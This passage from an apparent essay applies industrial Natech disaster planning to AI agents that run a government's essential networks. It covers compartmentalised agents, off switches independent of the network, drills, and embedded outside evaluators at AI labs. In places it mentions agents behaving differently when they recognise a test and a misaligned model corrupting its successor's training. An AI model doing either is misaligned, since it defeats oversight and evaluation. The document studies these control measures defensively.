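Plant designers keep dangerous equipment apart so that a fire at one tank doesn't reach the next. According to Necci and Krausmann, Natech accidents spread between units more often than ordinary ones, mainly because the natural event has weakened the barriers.

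The government could separate its agents by dividing the network into four parts, each with its own agents and passwords. If each part still had a 5% chance of an uncontained failure in a crisis, and each failure did a quarter of the harm, the expected harm would stay the same. But if the parts failed independently, the chance of losing all four at once would fall from 5% to about 6 in a million.

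Separation therefore mainly reduces the harm from each failure, which the tree leaves out. It might also lower the 0.5, because a team can contain a small failure more easily than a large one. The benefit would be much smaller if all four groups of agents ran on the same model, since one corrupted update could reach all of them. Using different models would help only to the extent that they failed for different reasons.

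As of 2026, AI has no obvious counterpart, such as a rule on how much of a country's defence may depend on a single model. Separation also has a drawback in a crisis, because agents that can't share data can't warn one another. Hackers could then use the same trick on all four parts in turn. One compromise is to let the agents share reports of attacks but not passwords or control, though false reports could still mislead all of them.

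### Plans that assume the lifelines are gone

The Kocaeli companies had planned only for an accident on a normal day. Krausmann and colleagues advise plants to assume instead that no outside help will come and, to be cautious, that the safety barriers won't work. Necci and Krausmann add that a plan should state which utilities the staff can count on, and what to do if both the main supply and the backup fail.

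In the example, the government team must therefore be able to stop the agents without relying on the developer, the internet or the network that the agents defend. The team would need printed instructions and a separate line to someone with authority. Industrial plants in disaster zones have a similar need, and Necci and Krausmann suggest portable radios with their own power and a reserved channel to the authorities.

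The off switch should also be placed where it will still work during a failure. Krausmann and colleagues recommend putting shut-off valves above the expected flood level, because people may not be able to reach them otherwise. Similarly, if the order to stop the agents travelled over the network they control, they could accidentally cut it off while disconnecting computers.

These plans would lower the 0.5 chance that the response fails, but the team would need to protect all three steps to bring the total down to 0.0024. Suppose a reserved line made reaching the official as reliable in a crisis as in peacetime, while the other two steps still worked only 79% of the time each. The response would then fail about 40% of the time instead of 50%, and the total would fall only from 0.0044 to 0.0039.

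Necci and Krausmann also advise operators to arrange shifts for an emergency that lasts several days and to name replacements for staff who are hurt or have fled. A network team might lose people to military service too, and few outsiders would know how to supervise its AI agents.

Since the Fukushima accident, US nuclear plants have had to plan for every reactor on a site losing all AC power at once, but governments and companies that put AI agents in charge of essential networks seem to have no similar duty.

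A saboteur could also use a stand-alone off switch for the agents, just as they could use the hospital's. Requiring two people to operate the agents' switch would slow the response when staff are scarce.

### Joint drills and outside assessors

After the Kocaeli earthquake, the companies investigated and found they had lacked the resources to respond. They bought more and stronger firefighting equipment, made it more compatible with outside crews' equipment, and added Natech accidents to their emergency plans. Krausmann and colleagues recommend testing such plans to find their flaws before a disaster. The OECD suggests planning for industrial accidents together with natural disasters and civil defence, so that everyone follows one chain of command.

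Drills are particularly useful for settling conflicts in advance. At Kocaeli, rescuers had to choose between searching for trapped people and escaping the chemicals. In the AI example, the armed forces might want the agents to keep running while a hospital wanted them shut off, and an hour would not be enough time to settle who decides.

A joint drill for the network team, the hospitals, the armed forces and the developer would lower the 0.5 failure rate and help the assessor measure it. The measurement would be rough at first. If the response failed in five of ten crisis drills, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 19% to 81%, and the yearly total from 0.0028 to 0.0060. Drills would also reveal less about the agents than about the people, because the agents may recognise an exercise and behave differently.

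Most of the practice has to happen in quiet years because drills held during a crisis are risky. They take up staff who are already tired, and the neighbour could attack during one or mistake it for preparations for war.

The nearest thing AI companies had to a Natech-style assessment in 2026 was outside assessors working inside the company. In October, Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their findings. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

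Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why assessors need this access. Outsiders used to mostly test the finished model, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model might already have caused harm inside the company, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do after an alarm.

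Assessors could therefore help lower the ordinary failure rate of 0.02 and check the developer's part of the response. They could also read any crisis plan the developer has, but these arrangements don't appear to require the developer to practise it with a government.

Outsiders can see only part of what the assessors find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from speeding up other developers. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

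A government using such a report to set the 0.02 would have to take much of the report on trust. The figure might also go out of date quickly. According to White's letter, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

A crisis could also weaken this safeguard. When a plant prepares for a hurricane, outside contractors are among the first people it sends home. An AI company doing secret work for a government at war might likewise send away its outside assessors at the same time as its staff began to skip tests.
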